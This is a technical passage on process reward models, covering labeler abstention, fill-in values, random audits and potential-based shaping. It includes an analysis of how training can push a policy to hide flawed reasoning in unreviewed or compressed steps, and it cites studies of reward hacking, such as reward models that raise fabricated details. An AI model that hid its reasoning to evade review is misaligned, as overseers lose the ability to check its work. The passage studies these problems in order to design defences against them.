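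*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of label noise. A flawed step gets a good label if the policy later corrects itself, and a sound step gets a bad label if the policy later makes a mistake. When one 7-billion-parameter model produced the completions, the automatic labels agreed with human ones only 61.0% of the time. Xie and colleagues first had a language model act as a judge and look for completions that succeeded by correcting the step in question, then stopped counting those as successes. Agreement rose to between 68% and 71%, depending on the judge.

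They then trained a PRM on the cleaned labels and used it to revise them. Whenever its score differed from a label by more than a set threshold, the score replaced the label, and training began again. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4% with the original labels to 44.3% after cleaning and 57.4% after the revisions.

The revisions are based on the assumption that a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong, not the score. The large gain suggests that this was often true on ordinary problems, but it is least likely to hold for unfamiliar steps. If step 3 of the coin solution had a correct label of 1 and the PRM scored it 0.02, noise-aware training would replace the correct label with 0.02. ActPRM would fail to request a label for the same step.

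#### A case where calibration held

Confidence doesn't always become less reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model rewarded the answers of a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, while the researchers recorded whether each of 25,600 answers per run was correct. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy never found answers that the judge consistently overrated. This is encouraging because the judge had not seen this policy's answers during calibration. But the judge scored complete answers instead of steps, and 100 training steps may be too few for a policy to find the judge's weaknesses, since PURE's policy began to exploit its PRM only after about 270 training steps.

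### Setting and checking the threshold

ActPRM's limit of 0.005 has no meaning outside the ensemble that produced it. Duan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and compared them on ProcessBench, the same benchmark they used to report results. Most combinations beat random selection at an equal budget, so the method doesn't depend on one lucky setting. A designer should still choose a threshold on rollouts from the policy that the scheme will train:

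1. Draw steps at random from the policy's current rollouts, and ask the best available reviewers to judge them without seeing the PRM's scores.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of steps that would trigger, and the PRM's error rate on the steps that would not.
3. Choose a threshold with an affordable trigger rate and an acceptable error rate, and confirm it on a fresh sample.

The designer should count sound steps that the PRM rejects separately from flawed steps that it approves, because rejecting sound steps discourages good methods and approving flawed ones rewards bad methods. Small error rates also add up over a long rollout. If reviewers check 300 untriggered steps and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1%. If each such step independently had a 1% chance of a mistake, about 18% of rollouts with 20 of these steps would contain at least one.

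Errors in real rollouts are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole rollout. In its tests, agents worked for up to 50 steps, and averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late. The sample should therefore be large enough to examine late steps and hard problems separately.

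The checks also have to continue during training and include steps that did not trigger a review. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that answer only when they are confident enough. Such a system can't certify a new threshold if it verifies only the cases in which it acted. Checking a random share of all cases preserves the statistical guarantee, but at a share of 10%, the bound on the expected time to certify a threshold is ten times as large. A confidence-triggered scheme has the opposite problem, because reviewers who see only the uncertain steps can't notice when the PRM becomes confidently wrong.

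Random checks will seldom find a rare method. If one step in 1,000 uses something like the coin trick, a sample of 300 will probably contain none. Reviewers can look for confident mistakes more directly by comparing the PRM's scores with the outcomes. The convincing wrong answers of Lightman and colleagues reveal flawed steps that the PRM scores highly. Reviewers can also examine right answers that contain a confidently rejected step. *VeriGate*'s low scores for many right answers on hard problems suggest that there would be plenty of these. Some will be lucky guesses or invalid shortcuts, and others will be sound methods that the PRM has not learned to recognize.

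## Letting labelers abstain on steps they do not understand

A PRM trained without examples of the coin trick can give it a wrong score with high confidence, but people who have never seen the trick often know they can't judge it. With the labeler's-choice trigger, a designer can let them leave the step blank, which is called *abstention*. The reward calculation still needs a number for the blank step, called the *fill-in value*, and a badly chosen one can undo the abstention.

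### What PRM800K's labelers could do with a hard step

Lightman and colleagues released their human step labels as a dataset called *PRM800K*, whose documentation describes two ways to abstain. Labelers could flag a single step that they did not know how to label, though they rarely used this flag. They could also give up on a solution if it was taking too long or the instructions were unclear.

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions but trained on only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeler could not complete. The paper doesn't report how many of the roughly 285,000 removed labels fall into each group, so the total is little help in estimating how often labelers abstained. Another researcher could count the flags and abandoned solutions, because the released files record each one.

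The labeling rules may help explain why flags were rare. A step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that a labeler could easily verify. It was positive if it met all these conditions and also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative.

Suppose a solution states in one step that 2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. This is correct and may be what the problem needs, but nobody can verify it easily by hand. That rules out a positive or neutral label, so a labeler who applies the rules literally has to mark the step negative. The rules are less clear about step 3 of the coin solution, which contains no computation. But a labeler who can't follow that step can't confirm it is correct either, so they have to guess, reject it or use the flag.

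In the second phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the labels, labelers stopped at the first negative step, so a mistaken rejection also left the later steps unlabeled. If a labeler rejected the coin trick at step 3, the PRM would not be trained on steps 4 and 5. Only 13.2% of the solutions in that phase ended in a right answer, so labelers also had few chances to approve an unusual method that worked. OpenAI did help unusual methods by giving labelers the final answer but no reference solution, so as not to bias them towards one path.

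The PRM predicted a probability for each of the three labels, so Lightman and colleagues had to decide whether to count neutral as positive or negative when they scored a solution. Their choice changed the result on the MATH test by less than one percentage point, which might suggest that the treatment of doubtful steps hardly matters. When they multiplied the step scores, counting neutral as positive gave 78.2% and counting it as negative gave 77.4%. When they scored each solution by its worst step instead, counting neutral as positive gave 77.6% and counting it as negative gave 77.8%.

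These figures are weak evidence about unfamiliar steps. Under the labeling rules, neutral steps were ones that labelers could check easily. The paper's main text describes them as subtly misleading steps or poor suggestions that are technically valid, but a labeler has to understand a step to judge it that way too. Unfamiliar steps would mostly be labeled negative or missing from the data, so changing the value of neutral would not affect them. The test also used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, so it can't show how they would affect the methods that a policy learns.

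### Why dropping a label does not preserve the abstention

The obvious way to handle a blank is to leave it out of the PRM's training data, which is easy to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human judgments, shows how a typical program stores step labels. The program puts one label at the end of each step and −100 at every other position, then skips the positions marked −100 when it calculates the loss. A designer can also put −100 at the end of a blank step.

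A PRM can do about as well when some labels are dropped. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains PRMs for biological reasoning, rates the reliability of automatically generated step labels in two ways and masks the less reliable ones. A PRM trained only on the labels that scored well on both, about 62% of the total, reached an F1 score of about 64%, almost the same as one trained on all of them.

A trained PRM usually can't abstain when it scores new rollouts, because it divides its probability between two labels, correct and incorrect, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes. If every labeler abstained on the coin trick, the PRM would have no training data about it but would still score the step when the policy used it. The policy would then receive a reward or penalty based on a guess. The buffer that Sun and colleagues added gives the PRM a third output, but it absorbs doubtful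 labels and does not learn from labelers' abstentions.

The designer has to keep abstentions as data. The PRM could have a second output that learns to predict whether a labeler would abstain on a step, and the training system could ignore the PRM's score when the predicted probability of abstention is high. Training this output requires many honest abstentions, so it won't work if labelers rarely use the flag.

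### An unobserved reward is not a reward of zero

Reinforcement learning has a formal model of missing rewards. The standard description of a task, a Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. A *monitored* Markov decision process adds a monitor, which shows the agent either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but the task hasn't changed, and neither have the rewards the supervisor would give if present. The agent's goal is to maximize the true rewards, including those it can't see.

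This differs from a task in which most rewards are zero. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms start with a high estimate for anything untried and lower it when the reward turns out to be lower. Here the agent takes the nearby coin but does not see its reward, so it keeps its high estimate and takes the same coin forever. If it had seen a reward of zero, it would have lowered its estimate and tried something else.

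Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested what happens when an agent confuses the two. A simulated robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only when it requests monitoring, which carries a penalty of 0.2 each time. The best policy is to learn the rewards and then stop requesting monitoring.

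- One agent treated an unobserved reward as 0. Watering a dry plant then seemed to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. The agent asked for monitoring all the time, even when it wasn't watering, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.
- Another agent ignored every step with an unobserved reward. It learned to ask only when it watered a plant, so it still paid for monitoring it no longer needed.
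- The third agent trained a reward model on the rewards it had seen and used its predictions instead. It soon stopped asking and did best, with little variation over ten training runs.

The third agent's reward model does the same job as a PRM trained on incomplete labels, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling also show how it fails. They monitored only half of the room and placed cacti in the other half. The agent lost 1 point for each cactus it watered but never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input represented the two differently.

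In a further test, the agent could see the rewards for ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained new kinds of plant. Each kind had a three-digit code. The agent watered the kind coded 1-0-0 about four times per episode, more often than the ordinary plants in the monitored half. It never watered two other new kinds, although it had seen no reward for any of them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the agent watered 1-0-0 plants because that code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, 0-1-1. A PRM could likewise approve or reject unfamiliar steps because of irrelevant features.

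The researchers then made the agent more cautious by training 500 reward models and optimizing for the worst predictions in random samples of ten. This cut the watering of the 1-0-0 plant to about a fifth, and the agent watered ordinary plants slightly more. This caution is sensible if a mistake could kill a plant, but in a reasoning model it would have the same drawback as an uncertainty penalty.

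Kazemipour and colleagues assume the worst about any reward that the agent can never observe. In their example, one path leads to gold bars and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can't see what it finds on the second path. It therefore takes the gold, even if the second path leads to the treasure. This choice gives the best guarantee available when the reward can never be observed. But their algorithm first makes the agent try to observe every reward it can. Similarly, a designer should look for a reviewer who can judge a step that a labeler left blank before penalizing it.

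These experiments used small simulated worlds. In a hybrid scheme, the policy always receives the outcome reward, and only the step reward is missing when a labeler abstains. A wrong fill-in value is therefore less damaging than in those experiments, but it can still change which method the policy learns.

### Choosing the fill-in value

Suppose a policy can solve a task by a familiar route or an unfamiliar one, and each route has one important step for reviewers to judge. They label a sound step +1 and a flawed one −1, and the weight λ is 0.2. The familiar route reaches the right answer 60% of the time. Its important step gets +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the rest, which averages to +0.8. The route's average reward is

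0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76

The unfamiliar route is better and succeeds 70% of the time, but reviewers always abstain on its important step.

| Fill-in value | Average reward of the unfamiliar route | Route with the higher reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | Familiar |
| 0 | 0.70 | Familiar |
| +0.8, the familiar average | 0.86 | Unfamiliar |

With a fill-in of 0, training favors the worse route even though nobody has criticized the better one. The 0 puts the blank step at a disadvantage because familiar steps usually earn a bonus. The unfamiliar route would have to succeed more than 76% of the time to overcome that disadvantage. At its actual success rate of 70%, it needs a fill-in above +0.3.

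Counting a blank as 0 has a different effect when reviewers only give penalties, as in the digit-crossing example. If a sound step scores 0 and a flawed one −1, the familiar route averages 0.58. The unfamiliar route stays at 0.70 because its blank step gets the best available score. Setting m_t to 0 in the general formula has the same effect as filling in 0, so it protects an unfamiliar step if the labels are all penalties, but not if reviewers also give credit.

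The correct fill-in is the average label that the blank steps would get from someone who could judge them. If a share p of those steps are sound, the average is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A fill-in of −1 is right if all the blank steps are flawed, and 0 is right if half of them are. The familiar average of +0.8 is right only if 90% are sound. A designer can estimate p by sending a random sample of blank steps to experts. If they find 80 out of 100 sound, the fill-in should be +0.6, and the unfamiliar route averages 0.82. The designer will need to update the estimate as the policy changes, especially if it starts to write more steps that reviewers leave blank.

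With GRPO, changing the fill-in value may not change the advantage. Suppose all four attempts in a group succeed, and three take the familiar route and get a label of +1, so each scores 1.2. The unfamiliar attempt scores 1.0 with a fill-in of 0 and 1.16 with a fill-in of +0.8. In both cases it is the only one below the others, so its advantage is the same −1.73 as before.

The designer can avoid this by filling in the missing label with the average label from the same group. Here that average is +1, so all four attempts score 1.2 and training doesn't discourage the unfamiliar one. The designer can also normalize the step labels separately from the outcomes, as *RLVP* does with its rule scores, but include only the labeled attempts. The blank attempt then gets a step advantage of 0, which is neutral because the algorithm has already subtracted the average.

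### Sending the step to a reviewer who can judge it

A single fill-in value can be right on average, but it gives a sound step and a flawed one the same reward. The next table shows the unfamiliar route's average reward in both cases, still with a 70% success rate.

| Treatment of the blank step | If the step is sound | If the step is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalize it with −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
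| Add nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Use the familiar average | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Drop the label and use the PRM's guess | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Escalate to a reviewer who can judge it | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Using the familiar average causes little error when the unfamiliar step is sound, since 0.86 is close to the correct 0.90. If the step is flawed, the reward is 0.36 too high. Penalizing every blank gives sound steps too little reward, and is reasonable only where a flawed step would do serious harm. The PRM's guess might be better than any fixed value if the PRM generalizes well, but the cactus experiment shows why a designer should check this first. Only escalation reliably separates sound steps from flawed ones, as is also true for steps the PRM is unsure of.

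Whether escalation helps depends on why the labeler abstained. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to give no answer. The case may be ambiguous, like a tumor whose measurements fall between benign and malignant, or it may be an outlier, unlike anything in the training data. Labelers can leave steps blank for similar reasons. If a solution says "by symmetry" without saying which symmetry, a second expert may be as stuck as the first, and having the policy write the step out in full would be more useful. The coin trick is an outlier for a labeler who knows only algebra, but someone who knows probability could settle it in a minute. A labeling form should therefore ask labelers why they abstained.

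But experts are expensive. If labelers left 5% of 800,000 steps blank and an expert needed ten minutes for each, review would take about 6,700 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 400 blank steps would take about 67 hours and give an estimate, to within about five percentage points, of the share that are sound. A designer could use that estimate to set the fill-in value and save the remaining expert time for blank steps that appear often or have a large effect on training.

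For mathematics, the step can also go to a proof checker such as Lean, which applies the same rules to a familiar argument and an unfamiliar one. Someone, or another model, first has to translate the step into a formal statement and find a proof. There are three possible results:

- A proof of the statement supports a label of +1.
- A proof that the statement is false supports a label of −1.
- If the search finds neither, the step should stay blank.

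Counting a failed proof search as −1 would be a mistake, because the search may have run out of time or lacked a needed lemma, which is more likely with unusual mathematics. With that penalty, the ceiling argument would apply to the proof search instead of the human reviewer.

A successful proof can also leave doubt about the step. In the coin solution, step 3 equates the infinite sum with the average number of tosses. Both equal 2, so a prover could compute each by algebra and confirm that they match without using the policy's argument. That would show that the claim is true, but not that it follows from steps 1 and 2. The translation can also be wrong, in which case the checker verifies a statement that the policy never made. A person who can't judge the original step may still be able to compare it with its formal version, which is usually easier.

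### Giving labelers a reason to abstain honestly

The theory of monitored decision processes assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. Human labelers sometimes violate this assumption by guessing. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, observe that online labeling platforms usually pay per completed task, so workers answer questions they are unsure about.

Whether labelers use an "unsure" option when they should depends on what it pays. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, point out that labelers will prefer to guess if choosing "unsure" pays nothing. If it pays as much as a correct label, they have no reason to label anything. A payment between the two works better. Suppose a correct label pays 1, a wrong one pays 0 and abstaining pays T. A labeler who is right with probability p earns p on average by labeling, and so earns more by abstaining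 when p is below T.

Shah and Zhou use a stricter version. The employer mixes some questions with known answers, called gold questions, in with the rest. Each gold question then contributes a factor to the worker's pay:

- 1/T for a correct answer
- 1 for a skipped question
- 0 for a wrong answer

The payment is proportional to the product of these factors. With T = 0.75, a correct answer multiplies the payment by 1.33, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to 0. A worker who is 90% sure expects answering to multiply the payment by 0.9 × 1.33 = 1.2, so they should answer. A worker who is 60% sure expects answering to multiply it by 0.8, so they should skip. Two correct answers and a skip give a product of 1.78, which drops to 0 if the worker answers the third question wrongly instead of skipping it.

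Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only payment rule that both makes honest skipping the best choice and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. In preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with more than 900 worker-task pairs, data quality improved consistently, often by a factor of two or more, at the same cost or less. They also extend the rule to several levels of confidence, which would let a designer collecting step labels give a "moderately sure" verdict less weight instead of discarding it.

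The questions in these experiments were simpler than judging a proof, and the rule's requirements are harder to meet with reasoning steps. It needs gold questions that represent the whole task, including unfamiliar steps, so experts must judge some of those before labeling begins. It also assumes that workers maximize their expected pay. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) drops the assumption of full rationality and models how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities when deciding whether to skip. Since one wrong gold answer can reduce the payment to zero, an anxious labeler might skip steps they could judge well.

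OpenAI's quality checks instead measured whether labelers consistently marked known errors as errors. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who agreed with at least 75% of the researchers' labels on 30 screening questions. They then placed 10 to 20 check questions in each round of labeling and removed people whose performance fell too far. As the paper describes the checks, labelers got no credit for recognizing a step they couldn't judge.

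Payment rules also can't correct overconfidence. A labeler who is certain that coins don't belong in an algebra problem will honestly reject step 3. Gold questions can reveal this overconfidence if they include sound but unusual steps. The employer can then train the labeler or send such steps to someone else.

Honest abstention can save money, but only when enough labelers are confident. Ding and Zhou compare the number of workers needed to reach a reliable majority verdict on a yes-or-no question. If everyone answers and the average worker is right with probability μ, the number grows in proportion to

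1 / (2μ − 1)²

If an ideal filter accepts answers only from workers who are right with probability T or more, and a share η of workers meet this standard, the number grows in proportion to

1 / ((2T − 1)² · η)

With μ = 0.6 and T = 0.9, the first expression is 25. The second is about 8 if 20% of workers qualify, but about 52 if only 3% do. Ding and Zhou count a payment for every worker, including those who abstain. Unfamiliar steps are likely to have few qualified reviewers, so using a general pool of labelers is expensive, and sending those steps directly to a specialist makes more sense.

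### When the model abstains

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer a question when the evidence is insufficient. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) rewards this behavior in models that answer questions about images. For example, a user might ask how to store the unlabeled capsules in a photograph. The policy first describes the image and then judges whether the description supports a confident answer, and a PRM scores both steps. If the policy correctly notes that the capsules have no label but then calls them clearly safe, the second step loses reward.

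Reddy and colleagues compared this with an outcome reward model trained on the same examples, with a label only at the end of each one. The policy was Qwen 3.5 2B.

| Training | Correct on clear images | Declined because of ambiguity, on ambiguous images | Declined because of ambiguity, on clear and safe images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.42% | 48.66% | 0.26% |
| Outcome reward | 54.67% | 48.34% | 11.7% |
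| Step rewards | 54.08% | 61.55% | 4.84% |

The step rewards made the policy decline more often on ambiguous images, with almost no loss of accuracy on clear ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Under a second scoring guide, used for the last column, outcome training also raised abstention on ambiguous images from 21.8% to 72.5%, compared with 91.1% for step rewards. Each method had only one training run. GPT-5.4 judged the responses and helped choose the ambiguous images, and no human annotators checked its judgments or its choices.

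The reviewer never abstains in this scheme. Every step in the PRM's training data has a definite label, and "I can't tell from this image" is the correct answer to some questions. The results therefore don't show what value a designer should fill in for steps that a labeler left blank.

In the coin solution, the policy may have good reason to be certain of step 3, and the labeler may also have good reason to leave it blank. If a designer confused the two kinds of abstention and had the training system treat the blank as evidence that the policy should have expressed doubt, the policy would learn to hedge whenever it used a method its reviewers didn't know.

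## Whether training moves reasoning into the unreviewed steps

If only judged steps can lose reward, a policy can score higher by writing steps that its reviewers will leave blank. The policy doesn't need to know that it has reviewers, because training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Any habit that happens to avoid penalties will spread, whether it is a terse style, an odd notation or an unfamiliar method. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this limited sense. A model has an incentive towards a behavior if the training signal makes that behavior more probable, with no assumption that the model reasons about rewards.

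### Why a blank step can pay

This example uses the penalties-only scheme from the previous section, with λ = 0.2. A rejected step scores −1, and a sound or blank step scores 0. The familiar route succeeds 60% of the time, and reviewers wrongly reject its important step 10% of the time. The example also includes a flawed route that passes the outcome check 65% of the time, such as an invalid shortcut that works on most of the training problems.

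| Route | Average reward if reviewers judge the step | Average reward if they leave it blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar and sound | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Flawed | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Unfamiliar and sound | They can't judge it | 0.70 |

The penalty works when reviewers can judge the flawed step, because the flawed route then earns 0.45 and the familiar route earns 0.58. If the policy finds a version of that step that reviewers leave blank, the flawed route earns 0.65, more than the familiar one. A blank raises the flawed route's reward by 0.20 and the familiar route's by only 0.02, so the incentive to avoid review is ten times as strong for flawed reasoning.

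The same thing happens within a single GRPO group. Suppose four attempts all reach the right answer, but two of them use the same invalid shortcut. One explains the shortcut plainly and loses 0.2 of its reward. The other compresses it into a dense line that the reviewer can't follow, and loses nothing. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 1, so the plain attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the dense one gets +0.58, the same as the two sound attempts. The policy learns to write the shortcut in the dense style.

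A policy can also leave the flawed step out. If it gets 1/4 by crossing out the 6s in 16/64, it could write only "16/64 reduces to 1/4", which is true and gives the reviewer nothing to reject.

In the same way, training can move flawed steps into the gaps that other triggers leave, such as harmful actions missing from the trigger's list or right answers whose steps no PRM scores.

Giving credit for sound steps would remove the advantage of a blank label, but if blanks are filled in with 0, the better unfamiliar route would score lower than the familiar one. The designer wants the policy to find the 0.70 route and avoid the 0.65 route, but the reviewers' labels are blank for both.

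### How far the outcome check limits the escape

Defenders of selective supervision can reply that the policy still has to get the right answer. In the example, the flawed route beats the familiar one only if it passes the outcome check more than 58% of the time. Crossing out matching digits fails on most fractions, so its success rate would be well below that on a varied set of problems. Better outcome checks, such as hidden tests for code, therefore make unreviewed steps safer without extra step labels.

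There is also some evidence that a gap in review isn't enough on its own to make a policy exploit it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against reward models that score whole responses. They used two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality, then tested the trained policies for bad habits, including sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a wrong answer the user had suggested. Neither of the smaller reward models detected sycophancy, but neither gave it extra reward, and it did not increase during training.

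Invented facts did become more common when the reward favored them. One reward model, built on Qwen, gave higher scores to confident details. Policies trained against it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The other reward model, built on Llama, gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Such responses also contain fewer checkable claims.

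In a hybrid scheme, the outcome reward determines whether training reinforces flawed reasoning in the unreviewed steps. The defenders' reply is therefore strong for mathematics with varied problems but weak for rules that don't affect the outcome, because harder tests can't enforce them. The remaining protection is to inspect some of the unreviewed steps.

### Random audits of blank steps

Suppose the training system sends each blank step to an expert with probability q, and deducts P from the reward if the expert rejects it. The expert rejects a flawed step with probability d, the catch rate, and a sound one with probability e, the false-alarm rate. The average rewards become

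Flawed route: 0.65 − qPd

Unfamiliar sound route: 0.70 − qPe

The flawed route falls behind the familiar one when qPd exceeds 0.07, and the new method stays ahead of the familiar one as long as qPe is below 0.12. For example, the system might audit one blank step in ten.

| Audit | Familiar | Flawed | Unfamiliar and sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| P = 1, d = 0.9, e = 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
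| P = 1, d = 0.9, e = 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| P = 2, d = 0.9, e = 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

When the expert can judge the steps, the audit produces the right order by a comfortable margin. In the last two rows d and e are equal, meaning the expert rejects sound and flawed steps equally often, so the audit can't distinguish them and only penalizes unfamiliar steps. A penalty between 0.07 and 0.12 can still produce the right order, but only because the new method succeeds more often than the flawed one.

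More generally, some audit setting will work if

d / e > (flawed route's lead over the familiar one) / (new method's lead over the familiar one)

Here the right-hand side is 0.07/0.12, or about 0.58. Now suppose the policy has only just found the new method and succeeds with it 62% of the time. Its lead is then 0.04, so the expert has to be at least 1.75 times as likely to reject a flawed step as a sound one. If d and e are equal, every penalty large enough to stop the flawed route also stops the new method. The ceiling argument therefore applies again when auditors reject whatever they can't follow and the method is still new and unreliable.

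On easy tasks, the new method may succeed no more often than the others. If every method nearly always succeeds, each false alarm pushes the policy away from the new one, with no extra success to offset it. A designer should measure e on sound but unusual steps before setting P.

#### Frequent audits or heavy fines

The formulas depend on q and P only through their product, so auditing half as often and doubling the penalty halves the auditing work without changing the average reward. Economists have studied this trade-off since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which models offenders as weighing the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. In Becker's model, a rare heavy fine deters as well as a frequent light one if the expected fine is the same.

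Wang and colleagues tested this during reinforcement learning. They audited each response with probability p. An audited response received its true-quality score z_g instead of the ordinary reward model's score z_p, and paid a fine if the ordinary score had been too generous:

R = z_g − F · max(0, (z_p − z_g) − τ)

The researchers set the tolerance τ at the level of overscoring that a tenth of responses exceeded before reinforcement learning, and kept p · F at 1. Other language models then judged how often the trained policy's answers were better than the starting model's.

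| Audit probability | Fine multiplier F | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.666 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 |

The frequent, mild audits worked better. Across the audited runs, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise. A response with a true-quality score of 1 that exceeds the tolerance by 0.4 gets a reward of −1 when F = 5 and −19 when F = 50. A few such responses can dominate a training update. The lowest advantage was −28.7 in the runs with 2% audits and −7.5 in those with 20%.

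Standard GRPO would remove these extreme values, because no advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1) in magnitude. But it also adds another reason to audit often. If every rollout succeeds and an audit penalizes one of them, the size of the penalty cancels out, as λ did earlier, so raising P can't make up for a low q.

The experiment used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and audited whole responses, so its exact figures may not carry over to reasoning steps. It also gave the auditor a fairly good measure of quality, which is the hard thing to get for an unfamiliar step.

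#### When the auditor also responds to incentives

A human auditor paid for finding mistakes, or a model trained to find them, may audit less once mistakes become rare. Agarwal and colleagues analyze this as a game between a *solver*, which may give aligned or misaligned answers, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to check them. At the point where neither can gain by changing its behavior,

share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

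audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a misaligned answer, r_audit is the penalty for an audit, and r_fp is the penalty for a false alarm. Ω is the solver's gain from a misaligned answer, and r_A − r_M is the difference between its rewards for an aligned answer and a caught misaligned one.

Suppose r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.1, r_fp is 0.5 and Ω is 0.1. The share of aligned answers is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. If r_A − r_M is 0.5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the difference to 1 halves the audit rate to 10%, but the share of aligned answers stays at 60%. The heavier penalty deters the solver at first, so the auditor has less to catch and audits less, which makes misaligned answers worthwhile again.

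Agarwal and colleagues note that training won't necessarily settle at this point, so they use a controller that keeps adjusting both sets of rewards. On programming tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations by as much as 52% relative to their best baselines. A designer who only needs to audit blank steps can use a simpler method and have a program choose them at a fixed rate, so that the rate can't fall just because recent audits found little.

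Random selection also has an advantage over auditing only the steps that look suspicious, because the policy cannot predict which steps will go unreviewed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to triggered ones, since agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### Rewards for progress and the problem of loops

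Partial review creates a different loophole when the step rewards measure progress. The problem predates language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so every trip forward and back earns 1. An agent that repeats this forever can earn more than one that reaches the goal. The slides also quote a 1998 experiment in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned rewards for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away.

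Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The action is a, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. This method is called *potential-based shaping*. With γ = 1, the added rewards over a whole rollout are

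(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the added rewards are summed over a rollout, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Rollouts of the same task share a starting state, so if the designer sets the potential of the finished state to 0, every rollout gets the same total added reward. The added rewards can then guide learning without changing which policy is best. In the bicycle example, a move back now loses the 3 that the move forward gained, so going round in circles earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

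The cancellation fails if reviewers score only some of the steps. Suppose a policy working on an integral makes a useful substitution, which raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.7, and then undoes it, which lowers the potential back to 0.2. With full review, the two steps score +0.5 and −0.5. If the reviewer scores the substitution but not the step that undoes it, each loop scores a net +0.5. With λ = 0.2, that adds 0.1 to the reward, so ten loops add as much reward as a right answer.

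A designer can repair this by calculating each step reward from the last state that a reviewer scored. After the first loop, the last scored potential is 0.7. When the policy makes the substitution again, the potential is still 0.7, so the step earns nothing. The sum over the scored states still cancels. Reviewers must then be able to judge the position after a blank step, even though they couldn't judge the step itself. They often can, since someone who doesn't follow a trick may still see that the resulting equation is simpler.

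Even a perfect implementation of potential-based shaping would not stop training from favoring the flawed route, because it preserves the outcome reward's ranking, and on outcomes alone the flawed route's 65% beats the familiar route's 60%. A penalty is useful for oversight because it changes that ranking. Potential-based shaping works well for speeding up learning when the designer trusts the outcome check, but it can't enforce a rule that the outcome check doesn't cover.

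### The objection to mixing the two rewards

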